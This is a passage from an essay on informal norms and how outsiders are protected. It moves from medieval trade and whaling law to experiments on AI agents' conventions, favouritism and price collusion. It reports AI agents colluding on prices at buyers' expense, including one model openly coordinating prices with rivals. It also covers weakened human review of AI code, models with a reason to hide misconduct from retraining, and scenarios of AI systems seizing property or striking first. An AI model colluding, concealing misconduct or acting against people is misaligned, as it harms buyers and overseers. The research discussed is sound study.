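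Some of Greif's evidence is disputed. He uses the Champagne fairs in France, the main international fairs of the period, as an example of joint liability. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie 2012) finds that public authorities, rather than merchants' communities, enforced contracts there. Greif agrees that the authorities were involved, since rules of 1260 let them bar a defaulter's compatriots from the fairs if his home town would not make him pay. So joint liability may have depended more on rulers than his model implies. The Florentine treaties and English charters are better evidence, although they too are mostly official documents.

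### People who are used to dealing with strangers

An outsider who expects to come back has some protection of his own. Suppose that a shopkeeper earns 1 each time he serves a customer fairly, and could gain an extra 3 by cheating him once. If the customer will return with probability $q$ after each fair deal, and never after being cheated, honesty pays when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \ge 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \ge \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

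Repeat business protects a customer only if he can go elsewhere. If there is only one shop, he has to return however badly the shopkeeper treats him. The women who spun for the Wildberg weavers dealt with them year after year, but this did little to raise their pay because the masters had agreed on a maximum wage.

Long experience of trade might also teach people to treat strangers fairly even when they gain nothing by it. Henrich and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, which covered 15 societies ranging from foragers to city dwellers. In one game, a person divided money with an anonymous partner. In another, the partner could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In a third, a bystander could pay to punish the divider. The team measured each community's reliance on markets, or *market integration*, by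 the share of calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering.

People in more market-integrated communities made fairer offers. The estimates imply that a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, would offer about 20 percentage points more in the first two games than one that buys none and follows a local religion. The difference in the third game is about half as large. These effects are big, since average offers in the first game ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. Markets account for only part of them, because the two communities also differ in religion.

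Henrich and colleagues suggest that larger and more complex societies spread because their norms let people deal successfully with others outside their families and friends. The comparison fits this idea, but it can't show that trade made people fairer. Communities that already treated strangers well may have attracted more trade. Market towns also differ from foraging camps in schooling, wealth and experience with cash, and 15 societies are too few to separate all these influences.

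People may also have understood the games differently. *Social Norms Theory and Development Economics* (Eriksson 2015) describes experiments in which people offered much less after a hint that they had won the money as a prize. Someone who shops every day may treat splitting cash with an anonymous partner as a kind of sale, while someone who mostly shares food with relatives may see the cash as an unexpected gift. The games would then show which norm people thought applied rather than how much they cared about strangers.

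Eriksson also summarizes the result as greater fairness towards people from other groups, which goes too far. The partners were anonymous but came from the same community. A villager might be generous to an unknown fellow villager and still cheat a visitor. The result is more relevant to how people treat neighbours they don't know than to how they treat outsiders.

The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz (2003) calls a group *loose-knit* if its members don't expect to meet again or can't learn about one another's reputations. He argues that cooperation may be about as common in such groups as in close-knit ones, but that it arises and is enforced in other ways. He also describes *intermediate-knit* groups, in which each person is among strangers but has companions he will see again. For example, a driver who would cut off a stranger might wait his turn if his boss were in the passenger seat.

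Some people behave better even in front of a stranger. Eriksson reports that people in New York's public toilets were much more likely to wash their hands when someone else was in the room, even though the two would almost certainly never meet again. In experiments, 60% to 70% of people will pay to punish someone who has mistreated a third person. Anomaly and Brennan note in *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law* that guilt can enforce a norm when nobody is watching, but only among people who accept the norm.

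These habits help outsiders who have nothing to trade and no group to defend them. But they are unreliable, because an outsider can't make a stranger feel guilty. People can even feel guilty for being polite to him if they have learned that it is wrong to be polite to someone like him.

### When courts enforce a group's custom

A court can protect outsiders from a group's norm, but it can also force them to obey it, as judges often did in the whaling cases. Ellickson counted about a dozen reported British and American cases over who owned a whale, and the judges accepted every custom that whalers had proved.

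Under Cape Cod custom, a beached finback whale belonged to the crew that had killed it. In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), a stranger found a finback that Ghen had killed with a bomb-lance and, instead of collecting the usual small reward, sold it to Rich, who turned the blubber into oil. Rich had never agreed to the custom, but the federal court in Massachusetts ordered him to pay Ghen damages.

The judge thought that nobody would hunt finbacks if the results "could be appropriated by any chance finder". He added that the custom affected few people, that local people had long accepted it, and that whalers had no other way to claim a finback. Rich could also have worked out that somebody had killed the whale with a bomb-lance.

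An example with invented numbers supports the judge's reasoning. Suppose that a whale is worth $70, killing it costs $40, and finding and reporting it costs $2. If finders could keep whales, whalers would lose $40 on each one that a stranger found, and they might stop hunting. With a $5 reward, the whaler makes $25 and the finder makes $3. Beachcombers would be better off with the custom than with no whaling, even though each would rather keep the whales he finds.

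It matters who sets the reward, however. If whalers offered $1, finding a whale would not be worth the trouble, but they might still insist on that price once a carcass was on the beach. Two centuries earlier, in 1688, the Plymouth colony had dealt with this problem by law, requiring whalers to mark their lances and fixing a payment in shillings for anyone who towed a dead whale ashore. A fixed sum protects a finder who is bad at bargaining and has no friends among the whalers.

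Courts that defer to custom may also favour established methods over new ones. In *Aberdeen Arctic Co. v. Sutter* (1862), a company's Inuit employees harpooned a whale off Greenland and attached a float to it, and a rival crew then took the whale. Attaching a float did not establish ownership under Greenland's fast-fish rule, and the court let the rival keep the whale because nobody had proved an exception to the rule.

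*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the standard example of a court refusing to accept custom as an excuse. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges met a storm off New Jersey, and the barges sank. Other tugs had heard the weather warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

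Ellickson's hypothesis can explain how such a custom might arise. Suppose a radio costs $50 a year and prevents an expected loss of $100, of which $20 would fall on the tug owner and $80 on the owners of barges and cargo. Everyone together would gain $50 from the radio, but the tug owner would lose $30 by buying it. A group of only tug owners would therefore do best with a norm of not buying radios.

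Richard Epstein suggests that courts should trust a custom when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and regularly trade places, because each then has a reason to support a rule that is fair to both sides. A whaler may strike first today and arrive second tomorrow, so he should want a sensible rule about contested whales. A rancher and a passing motorist never trade places, so the ranchers' view of how much care to take with cattle is weak evidence of how much they should take.

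This test fits the disputes among whalers better than it fits *Ghen*, since a beachcomber seldom owns a bomb-lance. A court could still defend the custom by pointing to the reward and the ties among people on that part of the Cape. *The T.J. Hooper* is also less clear than it looks, because the barge owners had a contract for the towing and could have paid more for a tug with a radio. Epstein thinks custom deserves more respect between people who have a contract than between strangers. But his argument is weaker if the barge owners didn't know which tugs had radios, or didn't know how much a radio mattered.

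Robert Cooter would have judges examine the incentives of the people who created a norm. A judge can't easily add up everyone's gains and losses, but he can ask whether those who enforce a norm also bear its effects. If they do, he has some reason to enforce it, but he should not defer to the group if much of the harm falls on others. Whalers' rules for dividing a catch would pass this test in a dispute between two crews, but a court deciding how many whales they could kill should ignore whalers' customs, because later whalers bear much of the loss.

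Cooter's test detects biased incentives more easily than bad results. A group with good incentives may still settle on a poor norm for the reasons Posner gives, and a norm that began as self-protection may happen to help outsiders. The test is still useful because a judge can apply it without knowing what a whale or a radio is worth to everyone involved.

### The case for leaving groups alone

Outside law can weaken informal rules that work well. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, modelled cooperation among traders and found that courts and communities tend to support different kinds of transactions, but that courts make community enforcement less effective. This can happen when courts make expulsion from a group less harmful. Suppose a trader would gain 8 by cheating but lose 10 if his group expelled him, so he stays honest. If courts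 then let him trade safely with strangers and recover 4 of that loss, he would lose only 6, and he will cheat unless the courts catch him.

Pearl (2014), in *Of "Texans" and "Custers"*, applies Ellickson's hypothesis to American Indian tribes. Pearl argues that many tribes are close-knit and that their geographic and cultural isolation makes informal norms especially suitable. Pearl concludes that state law is unnecessary for keeping order in these communities and that imposing it is harmful. In Pearl's view, recent legislation, including the Tribal Law and Order Act of 2010, is misguided, and tribal norms should take priority.

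Ellickson's own conditions support part of this argument. He doesn't expect a government to make good rules for people with whom it has no close ties. A tribe's members are the outsiders in their relationship with state and county government. They may have little influence over the state legislature, and county police may know little about how families on a reservation settle quarrels.

The argument is weaker when a tribe's norms affect someone with little power over the people who enforce them. Pearl treats norms as efficient when they maximize welfare as the community defines it, but that definition can leave out visitors or give little weight to a member who has accused a respected relative. Isolation helps members know and influence one another, but it makes it harder for people with little power to get help elsewhere. Informal pressure may have little effect on a non-member who commits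 a crime on tribal land and then leaves.

Anomaly and Brennan conclude that neither norms nor laws should always prevail, since imperfect processes produce both. Some norms help one group and harm another, and politicians and voters have biases too. The case for leaving a group alone is strongest when a dispute affects only its members and they can all defend themselves. The case for outside law is stronger when the people a norm harms can't influence it, as with the laws against racial discrimination. Tribes could also run courts that visitors and dissenting members can use, which would protect them without giving the state full control.

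### What an outsider must already have

The protections differ mainly in what they demand of an outsider beforehand.

| Protection | What the outsider must have | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **In-group policing** | A group whose cooperation or revenge the offender's group cares about | The offender's group has nothing to fear, or never learns who did it |
| **Joint liability** | A community that can seize goods or stop trade, and proof of where the offender belongs | The offender lies about his home, or his community is strong enough to refuse |
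| **Repeated trade** | Something others want, and someone else to trade with | The group agrees on common terms, or the outsider won't return |
| **Law** | Evidence, money and a court that the offender's group does not control | The jury sides with its neighbours, or the court adopts the harmful custom |

In-group policing and joint liability best protect outsiders who belong to strong groups of their own. A merchant from Florence had the support of his town, unlike a vagrant in the same market. Trade can protect someone without such a group, but only if he has something to sell or spend. The law can in principle protect even the poorest outsider, though he may need a lawyer who doesn't require payment in advance.

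A motorist who hits a cow in Shasta County doesn't belong to a group that the ranchers fear, and he doesn't buy cattle from them, so he has to rely on the law. He has to use it far from home, against people whom the local officials know. His insurer is in a better position because it may handle several such claims, which would make it worthwhile to learn how the local courts work.

People born a century from now can't retaliate, trade or sue, so they depend entirely on people alive today to act for them. In Greif's model of joint liability, each court counted only the welfare of its town's living members, and the system worked because some of them were young enough to want the trade to continue. Towns therefore had reason to look ahead only one working lifetime, which would not have been long enough to protect the whales from overhunting.

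## Norms and favouritism among AI agents

Experimenters can rewrite what AI agents remember about each other, which they can't do with people. Most of the agents in this research are *language models*, systems trained to predict human-written text and then, usually, to follow instructions. The experimenter gives each agent a description of the situation, a record of what has happened so far and a choice to make.

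A group of AI agents may favour its members because the models imitate the human groups described in their training data, or because the payoffs reward favouritism. Changing the payoffs should help if they are the cause, but may have little effect on a learned habit.

### Settling on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents meet and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five meetings, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a population.

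All four models settled on a single letter, three of them within about fifteen rounds of play across the population. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. The points give agents a good reason to converge. Two agents picking at random from ten letters would match once in ten meetings, so each could expect

$$0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 50 = -35$$

points, compared with 100 once everybody uses the same letter.

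Every letter earns the same points, so the points can't explain which one wins. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first meeting, consistent with no preference, and 56% of the time by their third. The models reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents then copied whatever had matched before, so the small preference for M grew into a consensus. Testing only a single agent's first choice would have missed this bias.

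Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the letter the group had not adopted. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the adopted letter. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents, much as the fence-builders in the earlier example drifted towards the norm that was easier to reach.

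A shared letter is a convention in McAdams and Rasmusen's sense, like driving on the right, but it isn't a welfare-maximizing norm. Any letter is as good as any other once everyone uses it, so the group has no bad convention to avoid. Nobody outside the game gains or loses. An agent that picks the wrong letter loses 50 points, but its partner does too, despite picking the right one, and no bystander punishes anyone. A test of Ellickson's hypothesis would need conventions with different payoffs and members who could sanction each other.

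### Agents that punish

Agents punish when experimenters let them, though not always usefully. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used a public-goods game, in which players can pay into a common pool that benefits everyone. People usually contribute less over time, but only one of eleven models did. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

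The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Agents paid to punish in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. This is evidence that the models weren't simply imitating human groups, and it suggests that willingness to punish isn't enough to produce a useful norm.

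Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. It works like Reddit, with topical communities where agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and communities developed their own norms, which agents enforced even across community boundaries. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) also found that agents regulated one another selectively, without human moderators.

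These norms are closer to Ellickson's subject than a shared letter is, because agents enforce them. But a model trained on millions of human forum posts may be imitating how forum members talk to rule-breakers. The site also rewards popular comments, so the observations don't show whether the agents are imitating people or responding to incentives. Some of the posters may not be agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site's first eight months, found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, but mentions continuing disputes about agent verification and human presence.

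### A shared taste for model-written text

The clearest evidence of imitation comes from a task with no payoffs. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, favoured the group called "we" and disparaged other groups. Some models with that training did the same.

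*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models also favour text that other models have written. Five models wrote alternatives to human-written product descriptions, research paper abstracts and film summaries, then chose between the two versions of each item. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

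The models may have favoured AI authors or only a certain style. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that the models weren't told who wrote each text, so their choices may not reflect recognition of AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that the human texts came from real shopping sites, papers and Wikipedia, and that experts typically write the shopping-site texts and papers, so amateurish human writing is unlikely to explain the choices.

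Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing. The extra preference for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, after adjusting for how much all the models liked each writer's text and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. The analysis would very probably have detected an effect of five points.

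Żatuchin also found that many choices depended on the order of the texts. One model chose the first text 92% of the time in one set of trials, and another chose the second about 90% of the time. Laurito's team showed every pair in both orders, so this order bias mostly pushed the results towards 50% rather than creating the preference. A more serious limit is that human judges rated text from only two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old.

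The preference looks like a learned taste, since no model earned anything by its choices and none punished another for choosing differently. Even so, a seller who writes his own product page may lose customers who shop through AI assistants, even if the assistants aren't told who wrote it. He could avoid this by paying for a model to rewrite the page, much like paying an entry fee.

### When the other group is human

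In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents. This favouritism disappeared when the experimenters described the other group as entirely human, but it could return when agents doubted that their counterparts were really human.

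Wang and colleagues think that models absorb favouritism from human text but also learn a rule about treating people well, which they apply only when they believe a person is present. This is plausible, but the allocators were dividing points between others, so they gave up nothing by being generous or partisan.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave AI agents arbitrary group names, such as Blue and Gold, and measured favouritism as the points an agent gave a member of its own group minus those it gave an outsider. When agents had to give away all ten points, the name alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points in the models that responded to it. When they could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about 2.

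After agents spent ten rounds watching how the groups treated each other, the gap grew again. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, this history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points to the effect of the name, and agents also favoured strangers who shared their group name. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. The table shows the resulting favouritism, where negative numbers mean that agents favoured the other group.

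| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of these models were copying the behaviour they had just seen. An agent with a fixed loyalty to its group would not have favoured the other side in the last column, and an agent maximizing its own payoff would have kept everything. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

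Conformity of this kind can make a group's first few dealings very important. In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its groups had no favouritism to copy. The invented history shows that the same model would have taken sides if its group had started differently.

An outsider's record could also outweigh the group's norm. When a member had been stingy to an agent and an outsider had been generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member. On 11 of the 15 models, an established member received about 9 points and a newcomer, who had no record, received about 1. Chen's groups contained no people, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents with a history of favouring their own group would also favour it over people.

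Training text can affect how much a model trusts particular kinds of people. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained on favourable descriptions of people who use AI with models trained on unfavourable ones. The models then played a trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner, who may send some back. Even after ten exchanges with a partner who reciprocated, the models trained on unfavourable descriptions sent $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant and $7.30 to a person described in general terms. The models trained on favourable descriptions sent about $8.60 to either. Both sets of models faced the same payoffs, so the difference came from training.

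*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites research suggesting that learning that a possible partner is an AI may make human players more or less likely to include it, and that this effect changes as they gain experience with repeated interactions.

### Cooperating with a similar model

Agents may also treat similar agents better out of self-interest. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected almost every time. The experimenters then told each agent how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated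 at 100%.

Invented payoffs can show the reasoning. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and someone who cooperates alone gets nothing. An agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability $b$, and will otherwise defect. It can then expect $3b$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating looks better when

$$3b > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

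This way of thinking is controversial, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker and defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when it was told the similarity was 80%, but it never cooperated when told the similarity was 100%.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoffs and seldom to the total for both players. They seem to have been responding to an incentive rather than acting out of loyalty, but the effect on people could be much the same. A model that reasons this way has less reason to cooperate with a person than with another model if the person's choices are less similar to its own. The experiments didn't test this prediction, because they paired agents with other agents. Models that reason this way are also easy to mislead,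 since some cooperated more in response to similarity scores that were random noise.

### High prices at the buyers' expense

Agents that cooperate with each other can harm third parties, and pricing is the best-studied case. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It was told to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge.

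Fish and colleagues report mainly prices and profits, but one can calculate the external cost from the experiment's demand formula. The buyers' gain below is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Per period | Competitive price (1.47) | Monopoly price (1.92) |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit of the two sellers** | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| **Gain to buyers** | 71.5 | 32.7 |
| **Everyone** | 116.1 | 100.2 |

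Moving to the monopoly price gives the sellers about 23 more and the buyers about 39 less. This is the same problem as norm B in the fifteen-person example, because the best price for the two sellers is not the best price for everyone.

Newer models behave similarly. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. They had already found that small changes in wording could affect GPT-4's prices. Its prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor. In auctions, two agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, at the auctioneer's expense. The figure was 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

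GPT-4 occasionally wrote that it wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The instructions told the agent to seek profit, but the statements about price wars may have come from its training text, though Fish and colleagues say they can't trace them to a source.

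High prices aren't necessarily a norm among the sellers, because a norm needs enforcement. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a market in progress and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. If the rival cuts its own price more than a seller maximizing only current profit would, it is punishing the undercutter.

Most models didn't punish price cuts. When the experimenters multiplied the currency unit by ten, many of the models' high prices also changed relative to the competitive level, which suggests habits about numbers rather than a strategy. GPT-5.2 was the exception among the pricing agents without special training. It matched a 10% price cut almost exactly, while a seller interested only in current profit would have followed a little over a third of it. It didn't do this when its instructions made only the current period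 count, so it was probably responding to the incentive to protect future profits. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. The sessions were shorter than Fish's, and prices in two of them were still falling at period 100.

Talk of price wars proved a poor guide to behaviour. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model by rewarding it for profit. One version, trained against a rival that copied its last price, learned to keep prices high and ignore what the rival did. Another, trained against a rival that often undercut it, learned to match price cuts. Each version then played against a copy of itself. In the main comparison, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 50% more than under competition. A seller in the first pair could increase its profit by cutting its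 price by 10%. In the second pair the same cut lost money, although only four of nine training runs produced such enforcement. Buyers paid the same in both markets, but a seller that tried a lower price would have kept it only in the first.

How a company uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and theory predicts prices near cost. Agents that saw the raw price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when they competed with agents of the same kind. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to use for the next 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. Both kinds sold in the same market, so the profit motive alone can't explain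 the difference.

If agents can send messages, they may agree on prices openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that several changes protect buyers from collusion between AI agents. With identical agents, prices were 22% above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10% when the agents differed in how much they valued future profits, and to 7% when one had better data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion. These changes weaken conditions much like those that make a group close-knit: good information and a shared interest in future dealings. Pairing a larger model with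 a smaller one didn't protect buyers, because one model led and the other followed its prices.

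## Would people and AI systems be insiders to each other?

The buyers in those pricing experiments were outsiders, since they paid the higher prices and had no part in setting them. But people and AI systems could also belong to one group whose norms serve both. Ellickson wrote about ranchers and whalers, so applying his conditions to people and AI systems is an extrapolation. It also has to cover both the case where AI systems are outsiders to a group of people and the case where people are outsiders to a group of AI systems.

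By definition, members of a group can help to enforce its norms, and the norms reflect their gains and losses. An AI system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Automated reviewers, for example, already enforce coding standards in software companies, but nobody adjusts the standards to suit them. A baby in Shasta County meets only the second condition, because neighbours care about its welfare although it can't enforce anything.

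### Who depends on whom?

Ellickson requires members of a close-knit group to be able to make life better or worse for one another. The staff of AI companies have more direct power over AI systems than anyone else, and the companies have begun to publish how much they still need those staff. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini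 releases* (2026). Both the report and Kavukcuoglu can be right if AI helps a great deal but still needs people at most steps.

Results at other companies are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If this pace continues, the 88% could fall quickly.

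These figures measure dependence, which isn't the same as power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The work would stall without either the engineers or the models. But engineers can resign or join a competitor, while a company can retrain or replace a model that refuses to work. The Wildberg weavers similarly depended on their spinners, but the spinners still couldn't raise their own pay.

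Most people don't work for an AI company, so they gain no direct leverage from the 88%. They can cancel a subscription, vote for regulation or sue. An AI system can refuse to help them, but what it refuses depends largely on how its developer trained it. At the moment, the developer has most of the power in both directions.

### Can people follow what agents do?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer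 had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human review with a written comment** | about 39% | about 21% |
| **An automated review** | about 19% | about 84% |

The company did not have to undo more changes than before, which may mean that automated review is good enough or that serious faults take longer to appear. He and his colleagues also point out that the share of changes the company accepts is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient.

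An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a rancher does, because a company can log every command the agent runs. But a neighbour who hears that Frank Ellis's cattle are loose again understands at once what has happened, while a log of ten thousand commands is useful only to someone who can work out what they did. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If those people couldn't explain the research, work on it would stop until they could.

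Such audits would spread information within a company, but perhaps little of it would reach anyone else. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help its competitors, may be a good one, but gossip doesn't circulate freely when the company it is about can redact it.

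An AI model may know a great deal about people in general, but one copy usually doesn't know how a particular person treated another copy yesterday, so it can't keep the kind of running account that Ellickson's landowners kept. A memory shared by all copies would solve this, but it would also give a private company a file on everybody's conduct.

### Reputation when agents can be copied

Copying can make a reputation more valuable or nearly worthless. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each serving one customer. A copy can make an extra 3 for the company by cheating its customer, and each customer's future business is worth 2. If customers judge all the copies by any one of them, a single exposed fraud costs the company 2,000. It should then want to prevent isolated cheating even if the chance of exposure is only

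$$d = \frac{3}{2000} = 0.15\%.$$

But copies of one model may all cheat in the same way. The company would then gain 3,000 and lose at most 2,000, so even certain exposure wouldn't deter it.

Replacing a model weakens reputation further. If the company retires the model and releases a new one under another name, customers have no record by which to judge it. Newcomers without a record fared badly in Chen's experiments with AI groups. If the company instead keeps the old name for a retrained model, customers may trust it because of what its predecessor did.

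Retraining also differs from the sanctions in Shasta County. Ellis's neighbours could make it unpleasant for him to let his cattle roam, but they couldn't make him prefer to fence them in. A developer can try to change a model's preferences by retraining it. This is a powerful way to correct behaviour, but it may be a poor deterrent, because a model might not care about being changed, and if it does care, it has a reason to hide its misconduct.

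The company outlasts its models, so it is the natural party to hold a reputation and pay for damage, much as a medieval town answered for its merchants. On this view, the company rather than the agent is the member of the group, and it is responsible for its agents as a rancher is responsible for his cattle.

### Who has basic rights now?

AI systems have none of the entitlements that Ellickson takes as given, not even a right to their own labour. A developer owns its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can copy, alter or delete them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

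The law could treat AI systems differently without treating them as human. Companies can own property, make contracts and sue, and many countries protect some animals from needless harm. But Ellickson's hypothesis doesn't currently cover relations between a model and its owner, any more than it covers relations between a slave and a master. The market price of the model's work reflects its value to customers and its cost to the company, but not any interests the model may have.

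That means a norm can be efficient at market prices without being good for both sides. It doesn't show that anyone is wronging AI systems, which may have no interests.

### Hanson's case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks basic legal rules matter more than whether people and machines want the same things. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares future robots to immigrants. Someone choosing a new country would care much more about having useful neighbours who keep the peace than about how those neighbours would answer a survey of values. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people needn't worry much about what the robots want.

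Hanson expects robots to eventually become far more capable than people. People would then be like retirees abroad, who have little to sell but own property they can live on. If the robots used the same law among themselves and with people, they would have a reason not to seize that property, because doing so would weaken the rule that protects their own.

Fear for their own property would deter AI systems from seizing people's property only if they couldn't easily separate the two cases. White people's property in the Jim Crow South was reasonably secure while black residents had much less protection, and medieval London exempted its own merchants from a liability it still imposed on others. A rule of seizing property only from humans would be simple to state and might not frighten any AI system. People would be safer if their property were hard to separate from everyone else's. For example,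 if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, seizing those companies would hurt the AI systems too.

The retirement comparison has another weakness. Workers support pensioners partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners can vote. An AI system will never become an elderly human, so people and AI systems fail Epstein's test of trading places.

A critic can also say that law depends on values, because it works only if those subject to it obey when nobody is watching and don't rewrite it when they have the votes. Hanson accepts that people might worry about newcomers voting to overturn the laws under which they prosper. The best defence of his position is that respect for law is much narrower than all of human morality, and so easier to instil. That seems right, but his position then depends on instilling that respect successfully.

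### Trade as a reason for peace

Hanson says little about why AI systems without legal rights would respect the rights of others. Salib and Goldstein (2026) take up this question in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that AI systems able to pursue long-term plans will probably have goals people don't want, and that each side will then have reason to disable the other first. The payoffs below are invented, and the people's payoff is listed first.

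| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
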